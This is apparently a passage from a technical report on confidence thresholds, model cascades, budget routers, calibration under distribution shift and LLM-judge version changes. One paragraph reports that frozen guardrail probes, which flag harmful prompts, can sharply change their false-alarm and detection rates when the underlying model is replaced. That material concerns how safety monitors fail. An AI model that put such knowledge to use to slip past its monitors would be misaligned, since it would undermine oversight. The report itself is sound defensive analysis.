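Walmart uses a cascade to judge how well advertised products match what shoppers search for. The cascade labels each pair of search and product from 0 (embarrassing) to 4 (excellent), and the company uses the labels to train and test its search systems. *AutoRelAnnotator* (Rokon, Desai and colleagues) reports that three trained people produced about 3,000 labels a day at $0.50 each. Since the third quarter of 2024, the cascade has produced more than 150 million labels.

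Three models run in order of size, and the largest takes 40 times as long per label as the smallest. Walmart trained all three on 1.2 million of its own labeled pairs. A model's label is accepted if its confidence reaches the model's threshold, which is 0.85 for the first, 0.80 for the second and 0.75 for the third. If no model reaches its threshold, the three vote, and a tie goes to the highest label.

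The models were overconfident when they chose the extreme labels, 0 and 4, and underconfident when they chose the middle ones. Rokon and colleagues therefore fit a separate correction for each predicted label. Their method, *isotonic regression*, uses past predictions to fit a curve from the raw score to the share that were right, with the constraint that the curve never falls as the score rises. Suppose that at a raw score of 0.90 the first model is right 82% of the time when it predicts a 4 and 93% of the time when it predicts a 2. A single correction might turn 0.90 into 0.87 for both, and both would clear the 0.85 threshold. Separate corrections would give 0.82 for the 4 and 0.93 for the 2, so the cascade would escalate only the 4.

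Rokon and colleagues fitted the corrections on 50,000 labeled pairs and tested the cascade on another 50,000.

| System | Accuracy | Compute, relative to the largest model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model alone | 88.9% | 1.00 |
| Cascade, raw scores | 88.2% | 0.50 |
| Cascade, one correction for all labels | 88.5% | 0.50 |
| Cascade, one correction per label | 89.1% | 0.50 |

Each accuracy figure has a margin of about 0.6 points, so the cascade's lead over the largest model is weak evidence that it is more accurate. Its main benefit is doing the same work with half the compute. Human annotators agreed with one another on only 89% of cases, which left little accuracy to gain. The separate corrections gave a slightly larger overall calibration error (0.017) than a simpler method that treats all labels alike (0.010), but they made the cascade more accurate. Here too, groups differed in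 ways the overall figure did not show.

The smallest model kept 74.5% of the pairs and was right on 91.2% of them, which leaves about 66 missed errors per 1,000 pairs, roughly three-fifths of the cascade's mistakes.

Rokon and colleagues refit the corrections every quarter on a rolling window of 50,000 samples, because stale ones "silently" reduce accuracy. They don't report how much or how quickly accuracy falls, so the quarterly schedule rests on their experience. One likely cause of staleness is a change in how often each label occurs. Each label made up 18% to 22% of the pairs in the test data, and real advertising traffic is unlikely to be so even. If truly embarrassing matches become rarer, a larger share of the model's predictions of 0 will be wrong, even at the same raw score.

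They do report that small departures from the input template used in training reduced accuracy by 10–15%. A programmer who tidies up how the search and the product title are joined could therefore do more damage than the per-label corrections repair, much as the X-ray upgrade in Aberdeen disrupted software that nobody had changed.

### Routers that keep to a budget

Language-model systems can also drift because prices change. OpenAI cut the input price of GPT-4o by roughly half in 2024 (Taberner-Miller, 2026, *ParetoBandit*). Under the cost rule, with an error cost of 10, halving the cost of an escalation from 1 to 0.5 raises the confidence threshold from 0.90 to 0.95. The old threshold then keeps cases that should be escalated, even though the queries, scores and answers haven't changed.

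Taberner-Miller's router has no fixed threshold. It predicts the quality of each model's answer to a query, adds a bonus for models it knows little about and subtracts a penalty for price. The query goes to the model with the highest total. The operator sets a ceiling on the average cost per request, and a *pacer* adjusts the penalty after every request:

new penalty = old penalty + 0.05 × (recent average cost ÷ ceiling − 1)

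The penalty stays between 0 and 5, and a small constant penalty is added to it. If recent spending is twice the ceiling, the penalty rises by 0.05 per request, so it goes from 0 to 1 in 20 requests. If spending is below the ceiling, the penalty falls. With two models, this works like a moving threshold, since the strong model gets the query only if its predicted quality advantage exceeds the penalty times the difference in price (on a logarithmic scale). A similar update can hold an error rate or an escalation rate constant.

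While the penalty is above zero, the router also excludes any model whose price exceeds the highest price divided by one plus the penalty. This always rules out the most expensive model, which the router can use again only after a period of spending below the ceiling.

The router receives only the result from the model it chose, and it reduces the weight of old results by 0.3% with every request. A result from 333 requests ago therefore has about 37% of the weight of a new one, and a result from 1,000 requests ago has about 5%.

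Taberner-Miller tested the router on 1,824 benchmark questions with three models, whose prices ranged from $0.00003 to $0.015 per request. In one experiment, the most expensive model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, became almost free for the middle third of the questions and then returned to its old price. The table shows spending as a multiple of the ceiling for the tightest and loosest of three budgets.

| Router | Tight: before | Tight: price cut | Tight: after | Loose: before | Loose: price cut | Loose: after |
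|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, no forgetting | 1.07 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 3.07 | 0.14 | 3.26 |
| Fixed penalty, told the new prices | 1.07 | 0.99 | 1.44 | 3.07 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| Forgetting, no pacer | 2.62 | 0.88 | 5.50 | 3.08 | 0.17 | 4.93 |
| Forgetting and pacer | 1.01 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.95 |

Only the full system never exceeded the ceiling by more than 4%. It also used the price cut to raise its average quality score under the tight budget by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fixed penalty did reasonably well under the tight budget but overspent threefold under the loose one, even before any price changed. Without the pacer, forgetting made overspending worse, because the router becomes less certain about the expensive model as old evidence fades and tries it again.

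In a second experiment, the mid-priced model, Mistral Large, silently got about 18% worse while its price stayed the same. Under the middle budget, the router cut Mistral's share of the traffic from 71% to 50%. After the model recovered, its share rose only to 54% over the next 608 questions, and average quality reached 0.863, compared with 0.885 at the start. Spending never exceeded the ceiling by more than about 1%. Without a ceiling, the router maintained quality by using Gemini more, which raised costs by 24%. When a model gets worse, either quality falls or spending rises, and using a pacer means accepting lower quality in advance.

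Taberner-Miller describes two other systems. PILOT (2025) spreads a total budget over a known number of queries, which suits a batch job better than an open-ended service. PROTEUS (2026) sets an accuracy floor and minimizes cost subject to it, but its penalty stays fixed after deployment.

The results come from a simulation that used recorded answers from every model to every question. A strong language model graded each answer, and the router received the grade at once. In real use, feedback would be noisy, late or missing for most queries. The pacer would still work, because the cost of a request is known immediately, but the router would take much longer to detect that a model had got worse. The ceiling also limits only the average cost per request, so total spending can double if traffic doubles.

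The experiments varied prices, model quality and the set of available models, but not the mix of queries. In the developer-tool example, a pacer with a ceiling of $67 per 1,000 queries would automatically raise the effective threshold from 0.4 to about 0.5. Spending would stay on target, but 80 to 100 users in every 1,000 would get the worse of two possible answers. The penalty would also settle at a higher level, so an operator who recorded it alongside spending would at least have a sign that the traffic had changed.

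## Models that stay confident on unfamiliar inputs

A model that is confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs escalates fewer cases, so costs fall while users receive more wrong answers. This is harder for an operator to notice than a router sending too many queries to an expensive model, which raises the bill. Researchers have produced this failure, which is shift B in the thousand-case example, in controlled tests with text, photographs and medical images.

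### Half the questions from elsewhere

Kamath and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages in which every answer is a phrase from the passage. They tested it on mixtures of 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from one of five other collections, based on sources such as news articles and web snippets. The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, but only 18% to 48% of those from the other collections.

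An operator who wants 80% accuracy and has only SQuAD to tune on would let the model answer every question, because it already exceeds 80% there. On the mixture, accuracy falls to 60% on average, so missed errors rise from 190 to 400 per 1,000 questions while the escalation rate stays at zero.

The experiment was more lenient, because it measured how many questions the model could answer at 80% accuracy with the best threshold for the mixture itself. The simplest confidence score was *softmax confidence*, the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. The alternative was a *calibrator*, a small classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right, using the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities.

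| Confidence score | Questions kept at 80% accuracy | Questions kept at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Softmax confidence, model also trained on another collection | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect score | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The other collection in the table was always different from the one in the test, and the figures are averages over all 20 pairs of collections. At 80% accuracy, the best calibrator kept 79 more of every 1,000 questions than softmax confidence did. A perfect score would rank every right answer above every wrong one. The model gets 59.9% of the mixture right, so with a perfect score it could keep all of those answers and add wrong ones until one kept answer in five was wrong. It would then keep 59.9/0.8 = 74.9% of the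 questions.

### Why the calibrator helped

Softmax confidence was lower on unfamiliar questions than on SQuAD questions, but not low enough to reflect the difference in accuracy. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other collections. If it answers 100 questions of each kind at that score, it gets about 125 of the 200 right. An unfamiliar question scored 0.61 also ranks above a SQuAD question scored 0.59, although the model is much less likely to answer the unfamiliar one correctly.

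The calibrator could partly separate the two kinds because passage length differs greatly between collections. Removing passage length reduced the share of questions it kept at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%, while removing all of the model's probabilities reduced it to 24.6%. The probabilities were the main signal, and passage length probably helped the calibrator estimate how reliable they were.

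The calibrator's gain depended on the mixture of questions. When all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all from an unfamiliar collection, softmax confidence did about as well. Within one collection, the scores are wrong in roughly the same way for every question, so they still rank the questions well. An operator who tests the score separately on each kind of input could find good ranking each time and miss a problem that appears only when the inputs are mixed.

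Training the calibrator on one unfamiliar collection helped most when the test collection was similar. Training on either TriviaQA or SearchQA, which both use web snippets as passages, improved results on the other. No collection helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. If developers had examples of the actual new inputs, retraining the question-answering model on them and using its own probabilities worked better.

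Some of the apparent overconfidence came from grading against a fixed answer key. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 of the most confident errors on TriviaQA and found that 62% were valid alternative answers or phrases that differed slightly from the expected one. On HotpotQA the share was 34%. Checking the cases a model did not escalate against a fixed answer key may also overestimate the number of missed errors.

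### The gap to an ideal score

The comparison with a perfect score works for any model that can decline to answer. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) calls the shortfall the *selective classification gap*. Suppose a model's predictions are right on a share *a* of all cases, and the model answers a share *c* of the cases.

- If *c* is at most *a*, an ideal score gives 100% accuracy on the kept cases.
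- If *c* is larger than *a*, an ideal score gives an accuracy of *a*/*c*.

The gap is the ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy at the same coverage. If a model is right on 80% of cases and keeps its answers on 90% of cases, the ideal accuracy of the kept answers is 0.8/0.9 = 88.9%. If their actual accuracy is 85%, the gap is 3.9 percentage points.

Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper limit on the gap that consists of five parts.

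| Part | Cause | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | The input doesn't settle the right answer | Cleaner or repeated labels, though some noise always remains |
| Approximation error | The model is too simple for the task | A larger or better pretrained model |
| Ranking error | Wrong answers score higher than right ones | Several models combined, or a model trained to predict errors |
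| Statistical noise | The validation set is small | More labeled cases |
| Optimization and shift | Training stopped short of the best model, or the inputs have changed | Better training, or adaptation to the new inputs |

The parts can add up to more than the actual gap, so they don't measure exactly how much each cause contributes. They also overlap, because a larger model often ranks its answers better and makes fewer mistakes, and a shift can damage both the ranking and the accuracy.

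Even without a shift, statistical noise can make a threshold's coverage miss its target. If an operator sets a threshold to keep 60% of cases, coverage on new cases typically misses that target by about √(0.6 × 0.4/*m*), where *m* is the number of validation cases. The miss is about 5 percentage points with 100 validation cases and 1.5 points with 1,000.

### What rescaling can't repair

Rescaling replaces each score with a new one from a fitted curve. If the curve always rises, the cases keep the same order. The top 60% of cases by score, for example, are the same as before and contain the same errors. So the accuracy and the gap don't change at any given coverage.

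In the question-answering experiment, suppose an operator refits the scores on an equal number of SQuAD and unfamiliar questions. A score of 0.60 becomes 0.625, the average of 80% accuracy on SQuAD questions and 45% on unfamiliar ones. The scores are now calibrated for the mixture, but SQuAD and unfamiliar questions that had the same old score still have the same new score, so any threshold either keeps both or escalates both.

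Rescaling works when a shift changes the scores but largely preserves their order, as in Aberdeen. It helps much less when the order is poor, as on the Philips machine in St. Gallen.

A correction can change the order if it uses information besides the score. Walmart's corrections did this by treating each predicted label separately, and the question-answering calibrator had a similar effect by using passage length.

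The most common form of rescaling, *temperature scaling*, divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. When there are three or more possible answers, this can occasionally reverse which of two cases has the higher confidence. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, two cases have confidences of 0.576 and 0.512. Dividing the raw outputs by 3 changes these to 0.411 and 0.428. Such swaps happen only with an unusual combination of outputs, so they rarely help much.

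Their experiments on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, support this. Temperature scaling greatly reduced the calibration error of three image classifiers but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because cases on which the networks disagree move down the ranking. However, it takes about five times as much computation, which is a drawback for a model meant to save computation.

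Training a second network can show whether a score leaves room for improvement. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small one to predict, from the first network's internal features, whether its answer was wrong. On CIFAR-10, an easier collection with 10 categories, the second network improved little on the model's own confidence. On CIFAR-100 and photographs of cars, it improved a lot, even after temperature scaling. An operator with enough labeled cases could run the same check before deciding whether to recalibrate or replace the score.

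### Corrupted photographs and another hospital's slides

Rabanser and Papernot applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to the CIFAR-10 photographs at increasing severity. They also trained a tumor classifier on tissue slides from some hospitals and tested it on slides from another, using the slide collection in Koh and colleagues' *WILDS*. As the shift grew more severe, the accuracy of the kept cases fell further below the ideal. The classifiers were confident in their wrong answers, so declining to answer no longer reliably filtered out the errors.

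However, a wider gap doesn't prove that the ranking got worse. If the scores carried no information, the model would keep cases at random, and the gap at low coverage would equal its overall error rate, which is 10 points at 90% accuracy and 30 points at 70%. A shift that causes more errors would therefore widen the gap even if the scores ranked cases no worse than before. The curves show that a fixed coverage protects users less after a shift, but not how much of that loss a better score could recover.

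### Many more escalations for little gain

Some systems do react to unfamiliar inputs, but they escalate far more cases without catching many more errors. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested models that estimate a number from an image, such as the volume of a heart chamber from an ultrasound. The models also gave an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The paper calls the share of intervals that do so "coverage", but this report uses *hit rate* to avoid confusion with the share of kept cases.

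One method used the network's internal features to measure how much each new image differed from the training images, and rejected the most unusual ones. Its threshold rejected 5% of the validation images. The table shows the results after two shifts. In a synthetic test, the model trained on images with 50 to 150 cells and was tested on images with 1 to 200. In the heart test, it trained on images of contracted hearts and was tested on images of relaxed hearts, which have larger volumes. The last two rows are calculated from the published rates.

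| | Cell counts (synthetic) | Heart volumes |
|---|---|---|
| Images rejected after the shift | 46% | 29% |
| Hit rate without rejection | 54% | 73% |
| Hit rate among kept images | 89% | 75% |
| Missed errors per 1,000 images | 59 | 178 |
| Missed errors if rejection were random | 248 | 192 |

In the cell test, rejecting almost half of the images was justified, since most of the rejected images would have had a wrong interval. In the heart test, the method rejected almost six times as many images as in validation and did little better than random selection. Roughly two-thirds of the rejected images had an interval that contained the true volume. People reviewing the rejected images would spend most of their time on cases the model had handled correctly, and 178 errors in every 1,000 images would still reach users.

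Gustafsson and colleagues don't know why the method worked on synthetic images and barely helped on real ones. They suggest real images may need a better model of what counts as familiar. Another possible reason is that unusual images aren't always hard. In the heart test, whatever made images look unusual had little to do with whether the interval was wrong.

In the October 2026 preprint *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis tested 12 methods of producing prediction intervals on engineering problems. The intervals should have contained the true value 95% of the time. Under the most severe shifts, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data, intervals from the 11 methods that always gave an answer contained it on average 40% to 75% of the time, depending on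 the method.

The remaining method could decline to answer. It gives more weight to validation cases that resemble the new inputs, and declines when there are too few such cases to support a finite interval. Under severe shifts it declined 85% of cases on average, and 98% on the five problems where the new inputs were entirely outside the training range. On the concrete problem it answered 3% of cases, with a hit rate of 67%. That rate is imprecise because it is based on about eight answers in each of five runs, but it is far below 95%.

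Lawal and colleagues consider the refusals appropriate, because the validation data contain no information about inputs outside their range. Refusing is reasonable when the alternative is an interval that is often wrong. But an operator who escalates 98% of cases is paying for a cheap model that handles only the other 2%. At the MMLU prices used earlier for routing, switching that model off would cost less.

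Escalations can also rise because the validation set is too small. In a milder shift, where old and new inputs overlapped, the method declined 76% of cases on a problem about the resistance of yacht hulls, where the weighting had left it with the equivalent of seven validation cases. It declined 1% of cases or fewer on the four problems where it had more than 120. With exact weights instead of estimated ones on six of the seven problems, it declined 28% of cases rather than 26%. A surge in escalations from such a method may reflect a small validation set more than harder cases.

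The preprint also shows that rescaling might work for some methods. Under severe shift, intervals from a group of five neural networks contained the correct value only 60% of the time, but they were generally wider for cases with larger errors. Stretching all the intervals could correct the hit rate, given a sample of correct values from the new conditions. Another method gave every case an interval of the same width, so stretching could not distinguish the risky cases. Tuning the methods on the old data didn't help either, since improvements there had almost no correlation with improvements under severe shift.

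A model can fail on inputs that look familiar. In one problem, Lawal and colleagues calibrated a low-cost air sensor on data from before December and then tested it through the winter. No more than 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range on any single measurement, but the relation between the sensor's signals and the true pollution level had changed. One common method's hit rate fell from above 90% on readings held back from the calibration period to between 69% and 74% from December to March. A system that escalates only unusual readings would have escalated almost none of the winter readings.

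### Current language models

Rabanser and Papernot also ran a small set of tests on Gemma 3, Google's 2025 family of open language models. They compared the 4-billion-parameter and 12-billion-parameter versions on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They used the probability of the answer's first token as the confidence score.

The larger model had a smaller gap on both tests, but it also made fewer mistakes, which shrinks the gap by itself. To account for this, the table adds the average gap that a model of the same accuracy would have with random scores, which is −*a* × ln *a* for a model that answers a share *a* of questions correctly. The last column gives the model's actual gap as a percentage of this random gap, so 0% means a perfect ranking and 100% means one no better than random.

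| Test and model | Accuracy | Average gap, points | Average gap with random scores | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 4 billion | 56.2% | 11.4 | 32.4 | 35% |
| ARC-Challenge, 12 billion | 68.9% | 9.1 | 25.7 | 35% |
| MMLU, 4 billion | 59.6% | 10.7 | 30.8 | 35% |
| MMLU, 12 billion | 74.5% | 8.2 | 21.9 | 37% |

By this measure, the larger model was more accurate, but its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The same calculation gives 36% for BERT's softmax confidence on the half-unfamiliar mixture in 2020, and 29% for the best calibrator. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but these small Gemma models did not clearly rank their answers better than BERT did, even though their inputs were not deliberately shifted. Temperature scaling reduced Gemma's calibration error but not the gap, while combining five fine-tuned copies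 reduced both.

The kind of question mattered much more than the size of the model. For the smaller model, the average gap on MMLU was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter of questions and 31.6 points on the noisiest quarter, where people and language models agreed least about the answer. Random scores produce an average gap of at most 36.8 points, whatever the model's accuracy, so the model's confidence on the noisiest questions was at best slightly better than chance. Some of those questions may have no clear right answer, and no score could rank those well. If a service's traffic shifted toward noisy questions, raising the threshold would mostly escalate more cases at random.

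Newer models can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident on particular kinds of input, as GPT-5-mini was on some toxic comments.

None of the Gemma tests changed the subject or language between tuning and use, so they measure the score on familiar inputs. A direct test could follow the 2020 design by setting the threshold on some of MMLU's subjects, applying it to the others, and measuring coverage and selective risk on each. The same design could use translated questions, since a model may know a subject well in English but poorly in another language.

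Under the cost rule, an operator should escalate all questions in an untested language until they have confirmed on a labeled sample that the confidence score can pick out the ones the model gets right. Kamath and colleagues argue against escalating every unfamiliar question, because their model got 40% to 50% of most unfamiliar collections right. But with an error cost of 10 and an escalation cost of 1, keeping a question that the model has a 45% chance of getting right costs 5.5 on average, compared with 1 for escalating it.

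## Changing the model behind a fixed threshold

In Aberdeen, an upgrade of the X-ray units changed the scores while the AI stayed the same. The reverse happens when a team switches to a newer or cheaper model. The same kinds of questions keep arriving, but the old threshold now applies to a different model's scores.

Some systems have no explicit threshold, because the model itself decides whether to act or hand the case to a person. Replacing the model can change that behavior too.

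### Models that decide when to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this kind of decision on records of what people had done. The models had to predict, for example, whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, or which of two movies a viewer would prefer. Each case came with a hint that gave the accuracy of a simple prediction rule on cases of that type, such as 91% for loan applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made its prediction, then chose in a second step whether to act on it or escalate.

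The researchers ran 250 cases of each type, plotted the escalation rate against the accuracy in the hint, and fitted a straight line. The model's switching point is the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% escalation, and a model with a higher switching point escalates more. The within-family gaps mentioned earlier, 25 points between the two Qwen3.5 models and 38 between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, are differences between these switching points.

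These prompts did not mention costs, so each switching point implies a cost ratio. Under the cost rule, the smaller Qwen3.5 model's switching point of 56% is right if an error costs 2.3 times as much as an escalation, and the larger model's 81% is right if an error costs 5.3 times as much. A company that moved from the smaller model to the larger one would get a system that behaves as if errors had become more than twice as costly. The larger Qwen model escalated more than the smaller one, but the larger GPT model escalated less, so size doesn't predict the direction of the change. These are models of different sizes, not successive versions, so they are only indirect evidence about upgrades.

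DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by removing the hint and finding the accuracy at which the fitted line matched the model's escalation rate. For example, if a model escalated 30% of cases without a hint, and the line reached 30% at an accuracy of 85%, they took 85% as its estimate. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type. The models' average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, although their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

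Overconfidence did not always mean fewer escalations. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate of its own accuracy, yet its fitted escalation rate stayed above 50% even for a hint of 100%. Swapping models can therefore change the self-estimate, the switching point, or both.

In the next test, the models were told that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% the right threshold. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating.

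| | No change | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, smaller model | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone did not help the Qwen model, because its predictions improved but it also escalated less. Stating the costs barely helped unless the model could also reason.

Fine-tuning worked better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the smaller Qwen model on worked answers that take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly at least 98% of the time in every setting, including movie choices, which were not in its training data. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and at a cost ratio of 4 it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned to apply the cost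 rule but still needed someone else to measure its accuracy, and that measurement is out of date as soon as the model changes.

### Newer judges can be stricter or more lenient

Developers often use a language model as a *judge* to grade another model's output. The grade can serve as a confidence score, so that answers with low grades go to a stronger model or a human. Replacing the judge then changes the escalation rate even if the model that writes the answers stays the same.

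Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. They used an *anchor set*, which is a fixed group of cases that both versions of a judge score. It had 48 research proposals adapted from machine-learning conference submissions, of which 12 were sound, 12 were flawed and 24 were ordinary. Each judge scored each proposal three times with the same instructions.

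GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and the average score fell from 5.96 to 5.25, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations. In the other pair of commercial models, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than the cheaper V4 Flash. The direction of the change also varied across three pairs of open models. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 seemed stricter than Gemma 3, and Mistral Small 3.2 gave almost every proposal the same score.

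Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found similar swings in essay grading on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 graded 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. The correlation with human grades rose slightly between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, from 0.51 to 0.53, so a team that checked only this correlation would have missed the 133-point drop.

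### From a score shift to an escalation rate

Suppose a judge's scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the system escalates answers that score below −0.84, which is 20% of them. If a new version of the judge lowers every score by 0.45, every answer that used to score below −0.39 now falls under the threshold, and the escalation rate rises to 35%. If it raises every score by 0.45, only answers that used to score below −1.29 are escalated, and the rate falls to 10%.

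The table applies the measured shifts to this example. Zhang and Yang also had both versions in each of three pairs score 220 more proposals, chosen without regard to known flaws. This larger pool is closer to what a judge would score in use.

| Change of judge | Shift on anchors | Escalation rate | Shift on larger pool | Escalation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 35% | 0.73 stricter | 46% |
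| Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 | 0.30 stricter | 30% | 0.11 stricter | 23% |
| Qwen 3.5 to Qwen 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 12% | 0.33 more lenient | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4 Pro | 0.42 more lenient | 10% | – | – |

The anchors predicted the Qwen shift well but understated the GPT shift and overstated the Gemma one. A team that planned for 350 escalations per 1,000 cases after the GPT change would have had about 460.

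The same shift changes the rate by a larger factor when the threshold is far out in the tail. A shift of 0.45 multiplies a 20% rate by 1.75 but triples a 1% rate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and flags prompts that look harmful. They set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model and left the classifier unchanged. In the worst of 18 tests, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. If people reviewed every flagged prompt, they would get about 15 times as many false alarms. The classifier's AUC changed by less than 0.006 in every test.

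That worst case came from replacing a raw base model with its instruction-following version, a bigger change than most upgrades. Shire and Kim also tested nine smaller updates: four new model releases and five steps in the training that follows the base model. Three of the nine changed the rate by a factor of two or more. One cut it to about a twentieth of its previous value and reduced the share of harmful prompts flagged from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUC.

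### Three kinds of failure

Zhang and Yang sort the effects of a new judge into three classes, each of which calls for a different response.

| Class | What changes | Trigger in the test | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Most cases get the same score | Over half the scores are identical, or sound and flawed cases score almost alike | Withhold the new judge |
| Order | Cases change places in the ranking | The versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself on a second run | Rescore all cases, or keep the old judge |
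| Origin | Scores move up or down together | Over 10% of cases switch sides of the pass mark | Calibrate on the anchors |

The triggers are limits for the test, separate from any escalation threshold. Zhang and Yang chose them after seeing results from the open models, then froze them before testing the GPT and DeepSeek pairs. Both pairs met the test's criteria for recommending calibration. In the GPT pair, 6 of the 48 anchors switched sides of the pass mark, whereas 4 switches would not have set off any trigger. The case for calibration was much clearer in the larger pool, where about 72 of 220 proposals switched sides. Calibration fitted on the anchors reduced that to 42.

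The frozen triggers covered only collapsed scores and switches at the pass mark, so the order test did not affect this result. Applied literally, the test would have required rescoring the GPT pair, because the two versions' rankings had an agreement of 0.85 (1 means identical), lower than each version's agreement with itself (0.89 for GPT-5.4 and 0.92 for GPT-5.5). A team could reasonably accept this small gap, but the test has no rule for how large a gap is too large.

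Mistral Small 3.2 is the clearest case of lost resolution. It gave 93% of a pool of 300 proposals the same score, although it still discussed each proposal's particular defects in its written comments. A threshold above that score escalates at least 93% of the proposals, and a threshold at or below it escalates at most 7%, so no threshold gives an escalation rate of 20%.

The same judge scored code reviews more leniently than its predecessor, but its scores still separated good code from bad. A team therefore has to run the test on its own kind of cases.

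### Resetting the threshold by quantile

If the scores have only shifted, the team can move the threshold to match without knowing the correct answers. It runs both versions on the same sample of recent cases and finds the share that the old version scores below the old threshold. It then sets the new threshold so that the new version scores the same share below it. In the example where scores shift down by 0.45, the threshold moves from −0.84 to −1.29, and the system escalates exactly the same 20% of cases as before.

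Shire and Kim reset their classifier's threshold on stored harmless prompts, which brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target on average. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a similar method that refits the whole score scale at every release of security software. For example, a calibrated score of 0.3 always corresponds to flagging 1% of harmless cases, so other teams' thresholds keep their meaning. On credit-card transactions that Berlin had not used for the fitting, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 1.02% of harmless cases.

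The reset needs far more cases than an anchor set contains. Estimating a 20% escalation rate to within 2 points takes about 1,600 cases, and Berlin calculates that estimating a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400. With 48 cases, a 20% rate is uncertain by about 12 points either way. Anchor sets also deliberately include extra flawed cases, so their quantiles don't match those of ordinary traffic. On Sunkavalli's essays, matching the score quantiles with only 100 human-graded essays left a typical error of 178 points, compared with 191 for no correction and 160 for adding the average difference.

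Small anchor sets are better at detecting a shift. In Sunkavalli's tests, regrading 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes. Detecting the smallest change, a difference of 19 points, took about 100 essays.

Both versions have to score the same cases, or a team can mistake a change in the inputs for a change in the model. Suppose a new version scores exactly like the old one, but difficult cases become more common in the week of the switch, as in shift A. If the team resets the threshold to bring the escalation rate back down, the cheap model keeps cases that it should have escalated. Shire and Kim likewise warn that a reset based on live traffic is vulnerable to a change in the share of harmful prompts.

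The old version may also become unavailable before anyone has compared it with the new one. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 mid-study because its provider had classed it as a legacy model. Teams that rely on a hosted model should store its scores on a large sample in advance.

Resetting the threshold restores the number of escalations but doesn't always escalate the same cases. GPT-5.5 replaced 18 of the 66 proposals that GPT-5.4 placed in the top 30% of the pool. But running GPT-5.5 twice also changed 12 of its own 66, so most of the turnover was probably noise from single runs. Averaging several runs would reduce that noise.

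### Errors among the kept cases

Neither the anchor comparison nor the quantile reset measures selective risk, which matters most when the new model also writes the answers. After a switch and a reset, the kept cases can contain more errors even though the escalation rate and the scores are unchanged, as in shift C of the thousand-case example.

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) shows formally that, given only a fixed predictor of correctness and inputs without correct answers, two populations can look the same even though answers at a given score are right more often in one than in the other. Berlin keeps the two checks separate for this reason. A detector that had stopped catching fraud would still fit the calibrated scale, so someone has to compare detection rates before each release.

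Resetting the threshold can also cancel an improvement. Suppose the new model is better, its scores are calibrated, and only 10% of cases now fall below the threshold of 0.90. Restoring the old escalation rate of 20% would escalate another 100 cases per 1,000, each with at least a 90% chance of being right, and under the cost rule the model should handle those itself. If the scores are still calibrated after the switch, the threshold should stay where it is, but checking calibration requires cases with known correct answers.

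Many decisions can still be wrong after calibration on human grades. At a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite gave the wrong pass/fail result for 57% of the essays in Sunkavalli's study, nearly always by failing essays that human graders had passed. Correcting the model's average score with 100 human-graded essays lowered the error rate to 26%, with 10% of essays wrongly failed and 16% wrongly passed. The human grades came from online practice platforms and contain errors, so some of the 26% may be the graders' mistakes.

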